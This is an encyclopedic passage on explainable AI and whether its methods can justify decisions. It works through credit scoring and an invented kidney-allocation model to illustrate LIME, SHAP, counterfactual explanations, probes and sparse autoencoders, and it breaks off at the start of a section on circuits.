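# Explainable AI and ethical justification

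## What explainable AI is and what ethics asks of it

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that make an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which learn rules for turning inputs into outputs by fitting examples, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote. A model may sort photographs, estimate whether a borrower will repay, or rank patients for treatment. Engineers use XAI to find out what their models are doing. Ethicists and regulators also want to use it to show people that decisions about them were right, and it is far from obvious that methods built for engineers will do that.

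### How a model can be visible and still opaque

In 2016 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Bank of America had refused a credit card to a Californian named Joseph, even though he had an excellent score of 820 on FICO, a long-established American credit rating. American law requires lenders to give refused applicants the "specific reasons". The bank's letter mentioned another number, a Credit Optics Score from a company called SageStream, which did not satisfactorily explain to Joseph how it had calculated the score. The score came from a neural network trained on phone and utility accounts, payday loans, online marketplace records and other data. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023), which retells the case, suggests that the company's own engineers might have struggled to explain the result.

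FICO's own score shows what is missing. It is a weighted sum of five kinds of information: payment history counts for 35%, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and credit mix for 10% each. In symbols,

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each x is a number that codes part of the applicant's file, each w is its weight and b is a constant. Raise x₁ by one unit and the score rises by w₁, for every applicant, whatever else is in the file. Each weight therefore has a meaning that a reader can take in by itself.

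A neural network also multiplies and adds, but in layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results become the inputs of the next layer. How much additional payment history changes the score therefore depends on which sums are above zero, which in turn depends on the rest of the file. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors on past cases. An engineer can print every weight and, given enough time, recompute any score by hand, but still cannot tell what an individual weight is for. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe a further obstacle in *Unboxing the Black Box*: a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

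A black box is a system whose outputs people cannot understand even by inspecting how it computes them. The term also covers systems whose workings are kept secret, and *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) classes both kinds as opaque. A system can be secret without being hard to understand, or the reverse. FICO keeps the details of its formula secret, but anyone can understand the formula's general form. Another company could publish every weight of a neural network, and the public would still not understand its outputs. Disclosure only removes secrecy, so a law that requires it may produce a large file of numbers without an explanation.

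### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A lender or a hospital can avoid the difficulty by using an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as FICO's sum or a short decision tree (a series of yes/no questions that ends in an answer). Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define such models as having an explicit decision logic on a human scale. The scale matters as much as the explicitness, because nobody can follow a tree with ten thousand branches even though its logic is explicit. Alternatively, the lender or hospital can keep a complex model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output.

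A decision tree is an interpretable model if it makes the decisions itself, and a post hoc explanation if a researcher fits it to imitate a neural network that makes them. A post hoc explanation can be wrong about how a decision was made. Someone who reads FICO's weights sees what produced the score, but a tree that imitates a network may agree with it about nearly every applicant and still differ on the one who asks for an explanation. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for the degree to which an explanation states what actually produced the output.

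Because of that risk, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, urged people in 2019 to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and to stop explaining black boxes after the fact. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) lists her article second in its citation table, behind a general survey of the field. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models wherever one will do the job, but they concede that nobody knows how to build one for language models, so post hoc methods are often the only option.

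Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one output, for example that this applicant would have got the loan with a salary above $50,000. A global explanation covers the whole model, as FICO's five percentages do. If the model is a weighted sum, every local explanation can be calculated from the global one. This doesn't work for a neural network, because an input that hardly matters on average may have decided a particular case. Someone affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant or a patient, usually asks for a local explanation. A regulator who suspects discrimination needs a global one, because a single refusal cannot reveal a pattern.

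Writers define these terms differently. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, for example, say "explainability" concerns why a system gave an output and "interpretability" concerns how it works inside, while many others treat the words as synonyms.

### From printed rules to a large literature

AI programs were once easier to explain. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s that diagnosed bloodstream infections, chained together rules that its makers had written by hand, so a doctor who doubted a diagnosis could have the program print the rules that had led to it. The printed rules were not always enough, and a later teaching system, GUIDON, added more rules to convey the strategy behind a diagnosis. But each rule had a human author, who presumably had a medical reason for it and could be asked. No one writes the rules inside a trained neural network, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to work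 out how to extract them.

Explainable AI remained a small subject for a long time. Doran and colleagues searched the proceedings of several AI conferences from 2007 to 2016 for words such as "explain", and at the main neural-network conference they found only a slight increase in 2016. By then DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had begun to fund the field. Its Explainable AI programme, which *ContextualSHAP* (2025) dates to 2015, aimed to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems, and DARPA published a summary of the results in 2021. Two post hoc methods still in daily use date from the same years. LIME (2016) fits a simple model in the neighbourhood of one output, and SHAP (2017) divides an output among the inputs using a formula from game theory.

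The number of publications has grown steeply since then. In the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found two works under "explainable artificial intelligence" for 2017 and 22 for 2018. Their search on 8 May 2025 found 934 for 2022, 1,274 for 2023 and 1,963 for 2024, a rise of more than half in the last year. Wider search terms return many more results. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) paired "machine learning" with various words for interpretability in another database, Scopus, and the two most productive pairings each returned more than 7,700 publications for 2025 alone. Many papers must appear under both pairings, so the two counts can't be added together, and they reflect how common the words have become more than how much researchers have explained.

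Much of this research proposes new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. In a spot check of 25 answers, it agreed with the researchers 88% of the time. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Few methods catch on. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) draws on thirty surveys that together cover more than a hundred explanation algorithms, about 82% of which appear in fewer than five of the surveys.

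Tests with people are even rarer. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers from Scopus and identified 128 (0.7%) that tested their explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search relied on certain phrases appearing in a title or abstract, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of the conference papers they examined. By either figure, the great majority of papers that aim to make a model understandable don't check whether people understand it.

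### What people want explanations for

The most straightforward purpose of explainable AI is debugging. An image classifier from 2017 learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures, and testing it on similar pictures did not reveal the fault. An explanation that marks the tag as the decisive region lets an engineer see the fault immediately. For this purpose, the explanation only needs to be accurate enough to find the bug, and it does not matter whether it is considerate or fair to anyone.

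Scientists use explanations of models to learn about the world. If a model predicts a chemical property well, the inputs it relies on may suggest a hypothesis about the chemistry. A literature search for *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found that at least 56 of 1,151 scientific articles (4.9%) used explainable AI for this kind of discovery. A language model first screened the articles and may have discarded some that qualified.

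Trust is a more ambiguous aim. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Twenty named trust among their goals, twenty named understanding patterns in data, eighteen named debugging, and three mentioned compliance with regulations. The sample is small and limited to people who build and study models, so we can learn little from it about what a refused borrower would want, but these respondents did readily name trust as a goal in its own right. More trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it, and an explanation that reassures people about a bad model does harm.

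The two remaining purposes are plainly ethical. The first is responsibility. A doctor or loan officer who acts on a model's output has to answer for the result, and she can hardly do so if the output is all she knows. The second is contest. A person affected by a decision may want to challenge it on its merits and have it changed, and to do that she must know what there is to challenge. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* goes further and claims that people affected by a decision mainly want to know whether it was justified, and that how the model works is secondary. It cites a 2021 experiment in which people who received credit decisions were less satisfied with an easily read decision tree than with explanations that did not show how the model worked. This evidence is at most suggestive. It counts against the idea that people want to see how the model works, but it does not establish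 that they wanted a justification instead, and the article itself calls its psychological claim speculative.

### Two questions and a patient

Anyone who hopes to use explanations for these ethical purposes has to ask first whether methods that passed their tests on one kind of task are reliable for another. Of the 617 conference papers, 46% demonstrated applications in computer vision. If a method indicates that a classifier recognised a dog by its ears, a researcher can find the ears in the picture, blank them out and see whether the output changes. For a decision about who receives an organ or a loan, there is often no such picture. The inputs are closely linked to income, neighbourhood and past treatment, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about which decision was correct.

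An explanation of a model's output can be true without justifying the output. Ordinary English makes this easy to overlook, because "explanation" can mean either. The dictionary entry that Doran and colleagues quote covers both a statement that makes something clear and "a reason or justification given for an action or belief". Philosophers distinguish the reason on which a decision was based from a reason that counts in its favour. If a lender's model refused an applicant because of her surname, a true explanation would be the best available evidence that the refusal was wrong. Doran and colleagues left the assessment of fairness and ethics to users, who have to apply their own understanding of society's standards to whatever the system displays.

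A simple invented case helps separate the two questions. A hospital uses a model to score patients for a donated kidney. The model considers three inputs: whether the patient has had a long wait (W), whether doctors expect a high benefit from the transplant (B), and whether the patient lives in a district with poor follow-up care (P). Patients who score at least 80 are offered a kidney. One patient meets all three conditions, scores 70, and asks why.

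Three yes/no inputs allow only eight kinds of patient, so the hospital could run the model on all eight and list the results on an index card. No one could do this for a real clinical model with hundreds of inputs. With the card, the patient would still have several questions. "Because you scored less than 80" is true but, like the letter Joseph got from his bank, not very useful. She would learn more from a list of the points each input added or subtracted, or from being told which input would have had to be different for her to reach 80.

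Suppose both of these point to her district. The doctors may then argue that a transplanted kidney is more likely to fail without regular follow-up, and that such a scarce organ should go where it will last. She may reply that she did not choose the clinics near her home. She may add that B already accounts for the expected benefit, in which case the model has counted the same bad care against her twice. The hospital can check this by looking up how the doctors arrive at B, but the card does not cover what the hospital owes to patients from badly served districts.

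## How feature attributions and counterfactual explanations work

The invented kidney model fits on one line:

f = 20 + 40W + 30B − 20BP

Each letter is 1 if the condition holds for the patient and 0 if it does not. Everyone starts with 20 points. A long wait adds 40 and a high expected benefit adds 30. Poor follow-up care takes away 20, but only from patients with a high expected benefit, because BP is 0 whenever B is 0. The hospital's idea is presumably that bad follow-up can waste a benefit only if there was one to waste. Here is the index card with all eight kinds of patient:

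| Long wait (W) | High benefit (B) | Poor follow-up (P) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |

Only patients with a long wait, a high expected benefit and good follow-up reach the 80 points needed for an offer. The patient who asked why she was refused is in the last row.

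This model is small enough to understand without an explanation method, so anyone can check the methods against it. The two families of methods are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the output, and counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the output. The product BP makes the example interesting because it is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on another. Without it, the model would be a weighted sum like FICO's, and an attribution method could return the weights.

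### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME relies on the fact that a curve looks nearly straight up close. There may be no weighted sum that fits a complex model everywhere, but one may fit it well enough around a single case. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it only has to query the model, without looking inside it.

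The program first describes the case as a list of things that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture. It makes variants of the case by removing some of these at random, and asks the model for its output on each variant. It then gives each variant z a weight according to its closeness to the original x:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally the program fits a simple model g to the results by solving

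ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

and z′ is the present/absent list for z. L adds up the squared errors of g, so that errors on close variants cost the most. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to keep g readable, by capping the number of inputs with a weight other than zero.

One demonstration of LIME used a classifier that sorted old internet discussion posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right about 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME revealed a fault that could not be seen from its accuracy. For one post, it had relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

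For the kidney patient, take the smallest possible neighbourhood, which contains her and the three variants that differ from her in one answer. Their scores are 70 for her, 30 without the long wait, 60 without the high benefit and 90 without the poor follow-up. A sum with a constant and three weights passes through all four points exactly:

g = 40 + 40W + 10B − 20P

High benefit has a weight of only 10 here, although the model's formula starts with 30B, because the formula subtracts 20 of those 30 points in her district. The fit shows how her score would respond to small changes, but not how she got to 70. The constant of 40 doesn't explain that either, since no patient on the card scores 40.

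The hospital chooses what counts as "near," however. If it widens the kernel until all eight kinds of patient count equally, the best fit becomes 25 + 40W + 20B − 10P. This fit halves the penalty for her district and gives her 75 points instead of her actual 70, though neither the model nor the patient has changed. A hospital that would rather not discuss districts has a reason to prefer the wide kernel, and a patient who sees only the three weights can't tell which kernel it used.

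*Regional Explanations* (2026) identifies the kernel width as one of LIME's weak points, along with two others. The variants are random, so two runs on the same case can produce different weights, and the usual way of drawing variants ignores how the inputs depend on one another. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make the more basic objection that LIME fits a new linear model for each person, so two loan applicants would get different coefficients from the same black box. They conclude that such a model rationalises a decision after the fact. The kidney example suggests that different coefficients are not enough to show this. High benefit is worth 10 points to a patient from a badly served district and 30 to one from a well-served district, so a method that gave both patients the same number would be wrong about one of them. The objection is stronger against anyone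 who reads one patient's weights as the hospital's general policy.

Researchers have since replaced most parts of LIME's procedure. *ABLE* (2025) mentions GLIME, CALIME and USLIME, which draw the variants in better ways. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with a tree, which could directly represent that follow-up matters only when the benefit is high. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also drops the linear model, and reports that its method, HF-LIME, imitated the black box more closely than LIME did for every classifier and dataset tested. These changes improve the fit but usually sacrifice some simplicity.

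Advice to users is mostly about checking explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which covers models that read tissue slides, recommends running LIME several times and comparing the rankings. It also recommends removing or restoring the marked regions to see how the output changes, while making sure the altered slides still look like real tissue, and comparing the marked regions with those that experts mark. This last comparison tests the model as much as the explanation, because an accurate explanation of a badly trained model should differ from the experts' markings.

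### Shapley values and SHAP

The other leading attribution method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 answer to how a group should divide what it earns together when its members contribute unequally. Babic and colleagues illustrate his answer with a shared car ride. If Alice, who has a better passenger rating, orders the car, the fare is $10 and adding Bob raises it by $10. If Bob orders it, the fare is $15 and adding Alice raises it by $5. Averaged over the two cases, Alice's share of the $20 is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50.

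For a model, the players are the inputs. Let N be the set of all d inputs and let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in a subset S are present. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S are already there if the inputs arrive in random order. So φᵢ is the average amount that i adds over all orders of arrival.

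Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four axioms. In their modern form they are:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole, v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every subset get the same share.
- Dummy: an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, so are its shares.

The kidney model illustrates the proof. Suppose that an absent input counts as 0, so that the comparison is with patient (0,0,0), who scores 20. The formula is then 20 plus three small games. The first is worth 40 if W is present, the second is worth 30 if B is present, and the third is worth −20 if B and P are both present. The dummy axiom gives nothing to inputs that play no part in a game. Symmetry and efficiency divide the game's value equally among the inputs that do, so B and P get −10 each from the third game. Additivity lets us sum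 each input's shares, so W gets 40, B gets 30 − 10 = 20 and P gets −10. Any game can be broken down into pieces of this kind, so only one rule satisfies all four axioms.

The three values sum to 50, the difference between the patient's score of 70 and the baseline's 20. They explain why she has this score rather than the baseline's. Half of the 20-point loss is now attributed to her high expected benefit only because the symmetry axiom requires an equal split. Shapley designed that axiom to be fair to players, but inputs have no claim to fair treatment. Basing an attribution on a theory of fair division doesn't make it morally better or show that the patient was treated fairly.

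Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Others had already applied Shapley values to models, but SHAP became the standard version. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the inputs in S, and proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties close to the axioms above. For a weighted sum of independent inputs, the SHAP value of input i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average.

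For other models the calculation is hard, because d inputs have 2ᵈ subsets, already more than a million for twenty inputs. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, KernelSHAP, is LIME with the weights changed. A variant that keeps k of the d inputs gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of d. With ten inputs, a variant that keeps one of them counts 70 times as much as a variant that keeps five. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and all possible variants, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice the program samples some of the variants and gets an estimate. For models made of decision trees, a later algorithm called TreeSHAP computes the values exactly in reasonable time.

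Their second shortcut has larger consequences. Computing the expected output "given the known values" requires knowing how the inputs are related in the population, which is difficult to estimate. KernelSHAP normally avoids this by filling in the missing inputs with values from other people in the data, as if the missing inputs were unrelated to the known ones. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) calls this version interventional SHAP and the original definition conditional SHAP. Interventional SHAP can run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with forty years of credit history.

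The two versions also treat proxies differently. A proxy is an input that stands in for something else because the two are correlated. Suppose the hospital also records each patient's postcode and the model ignores it. Interventional SHAP gives the postcode zero, which correctly describes the model. Conditional SHAP gives it part of the district's share, because the postcode helps predict the quality of follow-up and therefore the score. An engineer looking for a bug wants the interventional result, but a regulator worried that patients from some postcodes do badly may learn more from the conditional one.

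The baseline matters just as much. Here are the kidney patient's Shapley values against four of them, the last being an average over all eight kinds of patient in equal numbers:

| Compared with | Score there | Difference | W | B | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0): short wait, no high benefit, good follow-up | 20 | +50 | +40 | +20 | −10 |
| (0,0,1): the same with poor follow-up | 20 | +50 | +40 | +10 | 0 |
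| (1,1,0): her twin in a well-served district | 90 | −20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Average patient | 50 | +20 | +20 | +7.5 | −7.5 |

The first two baselines have the same score, but the district drops out of the second row because the baseline patient there has the same poor follow-up as she does. Every row is correct, so the hospital could truthfully give her any of them. Which one she should get depends on whom she is entitled to compare herself with, and mathematics can't settle that. If her complaint is that someone with the same wait and the same prospects got a kidney, she needs the third row. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with the function x₁x₂, where changing the baseline moves the credit from an even split to one input alone. They conclude that no attribution is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist to help researchers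 report theirs.

Even with the baseline stated, people easily misread a SHAP value as a prediction of what a change would do. The patient who sees −10 for her district may infer that good follow-up would add 10 points, when it would add 20. She may also think that she would lose 20 points without her expected benefit, when she would lose only 10. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows, with a model that predicts heart disease, that this misreading can get even the direction of a change wrong. Among patients similar to one patient in the data, the SHAP value for age rose with age, but the values of the other inputs changed too. When the researchers raised that patient's own age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. A SHAP value therefore doesn't show what would have to be different for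 another result.

Much recent work makes the estimates more accurate. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms such as BP to KernelSHAP's weighted sum and reports better estimates. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes how the most effective estimators fit a stand-in model whose exact Shapley values are easy to compute. A single run of the usual estimators gives no indication of how far off it may be. *Verified SHAP* (2026) addresses this with an algorithm that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds for neural networks, but takes much longer than one run of KernelSHAP. All three papers help a hospital calculate a row of the table above, but it still has to choose the row by other means.

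Better calculation may not help users, either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in what they substitute for an absent input. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, none of the eight improved the accuracy of decisions compared with giving no explanation, though explanations consistently made the reviewers more confident. The usual technical measures of quality also did not predict which explanations people found clear.

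### Gradients and heat maps

For images, the best-known explanations are heat maps, which colour the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. Programs can compute it quickly for a neural network. If the three kidney inputs could take fractional values, the gradients for the patient would be 40, 10 and −20, the same as in the narrow LIME fit. Integrated Gradients (2017) adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x, so that φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα. From the baseline (0,0,0) it returns 40, 20 and −10, the same as the Shapley values. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same. A heat map can show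 where in the picture the score came from, but not what the network found there. When the bright region is a face, the network might have responded to a smile or to skin colour, and the difference matters greatly for whether the decision was ethical.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining a decision without assigning each input a share of the output. They would tell a refused loan applicant that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. In general, such an explanation gives the values of certain inputs and states that the output would have been different if those inputs had had other specified values and everything else had stayed the same. The applicant can understand it without knowing how the model works.

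There are usually many such statements, so the program looks for the one with the smallest change. Training a model means keeping the data fixed and adjusting the weights until the errors are small. Wachter and colleagues turn this around, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the data:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, x′ the altered one and y′ the desired output. The first term penalises an x′ that misses the desired output and the second penalises distance from x. The program raises λ step by step until x′ comes close enough to y′. As a first choice of distance they suggest

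d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k normally varies from person to person. Dividing by it makes a change cheap if people differ widely in that respect. Adding up plain differences, rather than squared ones, favours explanations that change a few inputs and leave the rest alone.

The choice of distance measure can determine whether a counterfactual makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then looked for changes to these inputs that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With an ordinary squared distance, the counterfactuals included fractional and negative values for race. After they restricted race to its two codes, one student's counterfactual lowered the grade-point average from 3.7 to −1.6.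 When they also adjusted for the spread of each input, that student's grade-point average fell only to 3.5, and a change in the exam score accounted for the rest of the change in the prediction.

The restricted search also produced counterfactuals that changed Black students' race to white, which is evidence that the network treated them differently because of race. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the output depends. In the index card example, a patient with a short wait, a high expected benefit and good follow-up scores 50, and the nearest change that would get her an offer is from a short wait to a long one. Her explanation would not mention her district, although she would have scored 30 in a badly served one.

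The median absolute deviation of a yes/no input is zero whenever one answer is more common than the other, and we can't divide by zero, so we measure distance by the number of changed answers instead. For the patient with 70 points, changing P to 0 is the only one of the three single changes that leads to an offer, with a score of 90. She would therefore learn that she would have been offered a kidney if her district had good follow-up care. This explanation shows what would have changed the result more directly than any attribution does, but it doesn't show how she reached 70 points. It leaves out her long wait, which is worth 40 points.

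*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) notes that Wachter and colleagues' algorithm now mostly serves as a baseline for newer ones, very few of which prioritise making the altered case plausible. The newer methods generally keep the optimisation and add terms to it. *ACE* (2025) adds penalties for changing many inputs and for producing cases unlike any in the data, and it excludes changes to inputs that a person can't alter, such as age. Among the methods that *PAR* (2026) reviews, DiCE looks for several different counterfactuals at once, and LiCE (2025) uses a statistical model of the data to keep its counterfactuals likely. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead trains the model itself so that its counterfactuals are plausible and respect the limits on what people can change.

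Excluding what people can't change makes sense if the explanation is meant as advice. But if a patient wants to know whether the decision was right, the exclusion can remove the thing she would object to. If the hospital's software lists district as unchangeable, it would find no counterfactual for her, because no patient with poor follow-up scores more than 70. The program would report that it had found nothing, without mentioning her district, the one input that kept her from getting the kidney.

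A single counterfactual also reveals little about a complicated model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. They prove that counterfactuals and gradients fail this test if the model may be any differentiable function, and that SHAP fails it if the model may be any decision tree. An applicant who is told to save £10,000 more can't infer that £12,000 would also be enough, or that turning a year older won't matter.

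Their remedy in 2026 was the explanation card, on which the provider of an explanation must also state the region in which it holds. They prove that a counterfactual with such a region attached is informative again. In their example, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. It also states that a larger deposit would work, but that the advice no longer holds if she opens a checking account. The kidney patient's card would have to state that good follow-up brings an offer only as long as her doctors still expect a high benefit. If they no longer expected one, she would score 60 in any district.

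## How researchers explain the inside of a neural network

The kidney model had three inputs, and the patient could understand each of them. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude, takes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, adds one of those tokens to the string, and repeats this until the answer is complete. An attribution method can assign each prompt token a share of one of these probabilities. Doing this for every token in a 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt produces at least 200,000 numbers.

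A bigger problem is that the factor that mattered may not appear in the prompt. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can work out that the animal is a spider, but an attribution can't give "spider" a share because the word isn't in the prompt. If the attribution marks "webs" and "legs", we can't tell whether the model identified the spider or just associates webs with the number eight. Discrimination can go undetected for the same reason. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes that Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* mention the patient's race. A language model might infer race from the rest of a note, and no attribution over the words would show race as a factor.

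Newer methods therefore examine activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Researchers usually call this work mechanistic interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys it. In a language model, each token has a list of several thousand numbers that every layer takes as input and adds to. Below, h stands for this list at one layer.

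### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of a text from h. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here p is the estimated probability that the text has the property, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this for 113 yes/no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They ran a language model on labelled texts, saved h at the last token of each, fitted the probe, and tested it on other texts. The language model stays the same throughout.

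If the probe does well on new texts, h contains information about the property in a form that a simple classifier can read, but the model may not use that information. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which probes were accurate even for properties that the model did not need for its task. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), among cases where the model had answered wrongly, a probe recovered the correct answer from the last layer 73.9% of the time.

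Suppose the hospital's kidney model is a network that stores W, B, P and a copy of the patient's postcode, then calculates the score from the first three. A probe could read the postcode perfectly, although the score doesn't depend on it. To find out what the score does depend on, an engineer has to perform an intervention, which means changing a stored value and letting the rest of the calculation run. Changing the postcode leaves the patient's score at 70, but changing P from 1 to 0 raises it to 90.

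The engineer can still choose the wrong thing to change. If postcodes predict the quality of follow-up care, a probe trained to detect poor follow-up may detect the postcode instead of P. Erasing what the probe detects would then leave the score at 70, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that her district made no difference.

Amnesic probing, a method from 2021, erases the property more thoroughly. Researchers train a probe, subtract the component along w from every h, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe can find the property. They then run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure how much its behaviour changes. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), the method's inventors found no correlation between how well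 a probe could detect a property and how much the property mattered to the task.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a probe to find only the concepts they think to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to list the model's concepts without labelled examples. Single units are too ambiguous to serve as this list. A common hypothesis is that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across many units. The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

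An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. It turns h into a much longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature activations to zero, and λ sets its weight. Each column of W₂ is the direction dᵢ of one feature, so ĥ is a constant plus a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

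Suppose h and every direction have length 1. A single feature that points along h can rebuild it with a penalty of λ. Two features at right angles that contribute equally must each have a strength of about 0.71, which brings the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dedicated feature for any pattern that occurs often, but the formula does not guarantee that the pattern is a concept a person would recognise.

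Newer versions often drop the penalty and keep only the k largest features for each h. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports results for an SAE with 16 million features. The features have no names, so researchers collect the texts on which a feature is most active and usually ask another language model to describe what these texts have in common. The description depends on which texts they collect. One feature had the label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" in a public database, but Ahsan and Wallace found it active on heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

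SAEs have also done poorly against simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features make better probes. For each of 113 questions, they chose the best of several ordinary probing methods on one set of data and tested it on another, then repeated the process with SAE-based probes among the candidates. SAE-based probes were chosen for 14 questions, but adding them to the candidates slightly lowered average performance. They also gave no consistent gain when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or examples were mislabelled.

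*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network keeps its random starting values. When a probe could use five features, the partly random versions scored only 3–8% lower, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. SAEs may still help researchers decide what to investigate, since they can find associations that nobody had thought to label. Researchers then have to test whether the model uses those associations.

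### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a set of internal parts, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. Researchers trace circuits to learn how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. For the prompt about webs, a circuit might connect "spins webs" to a spider feature, which combines with "legs" to produce the answer 8.

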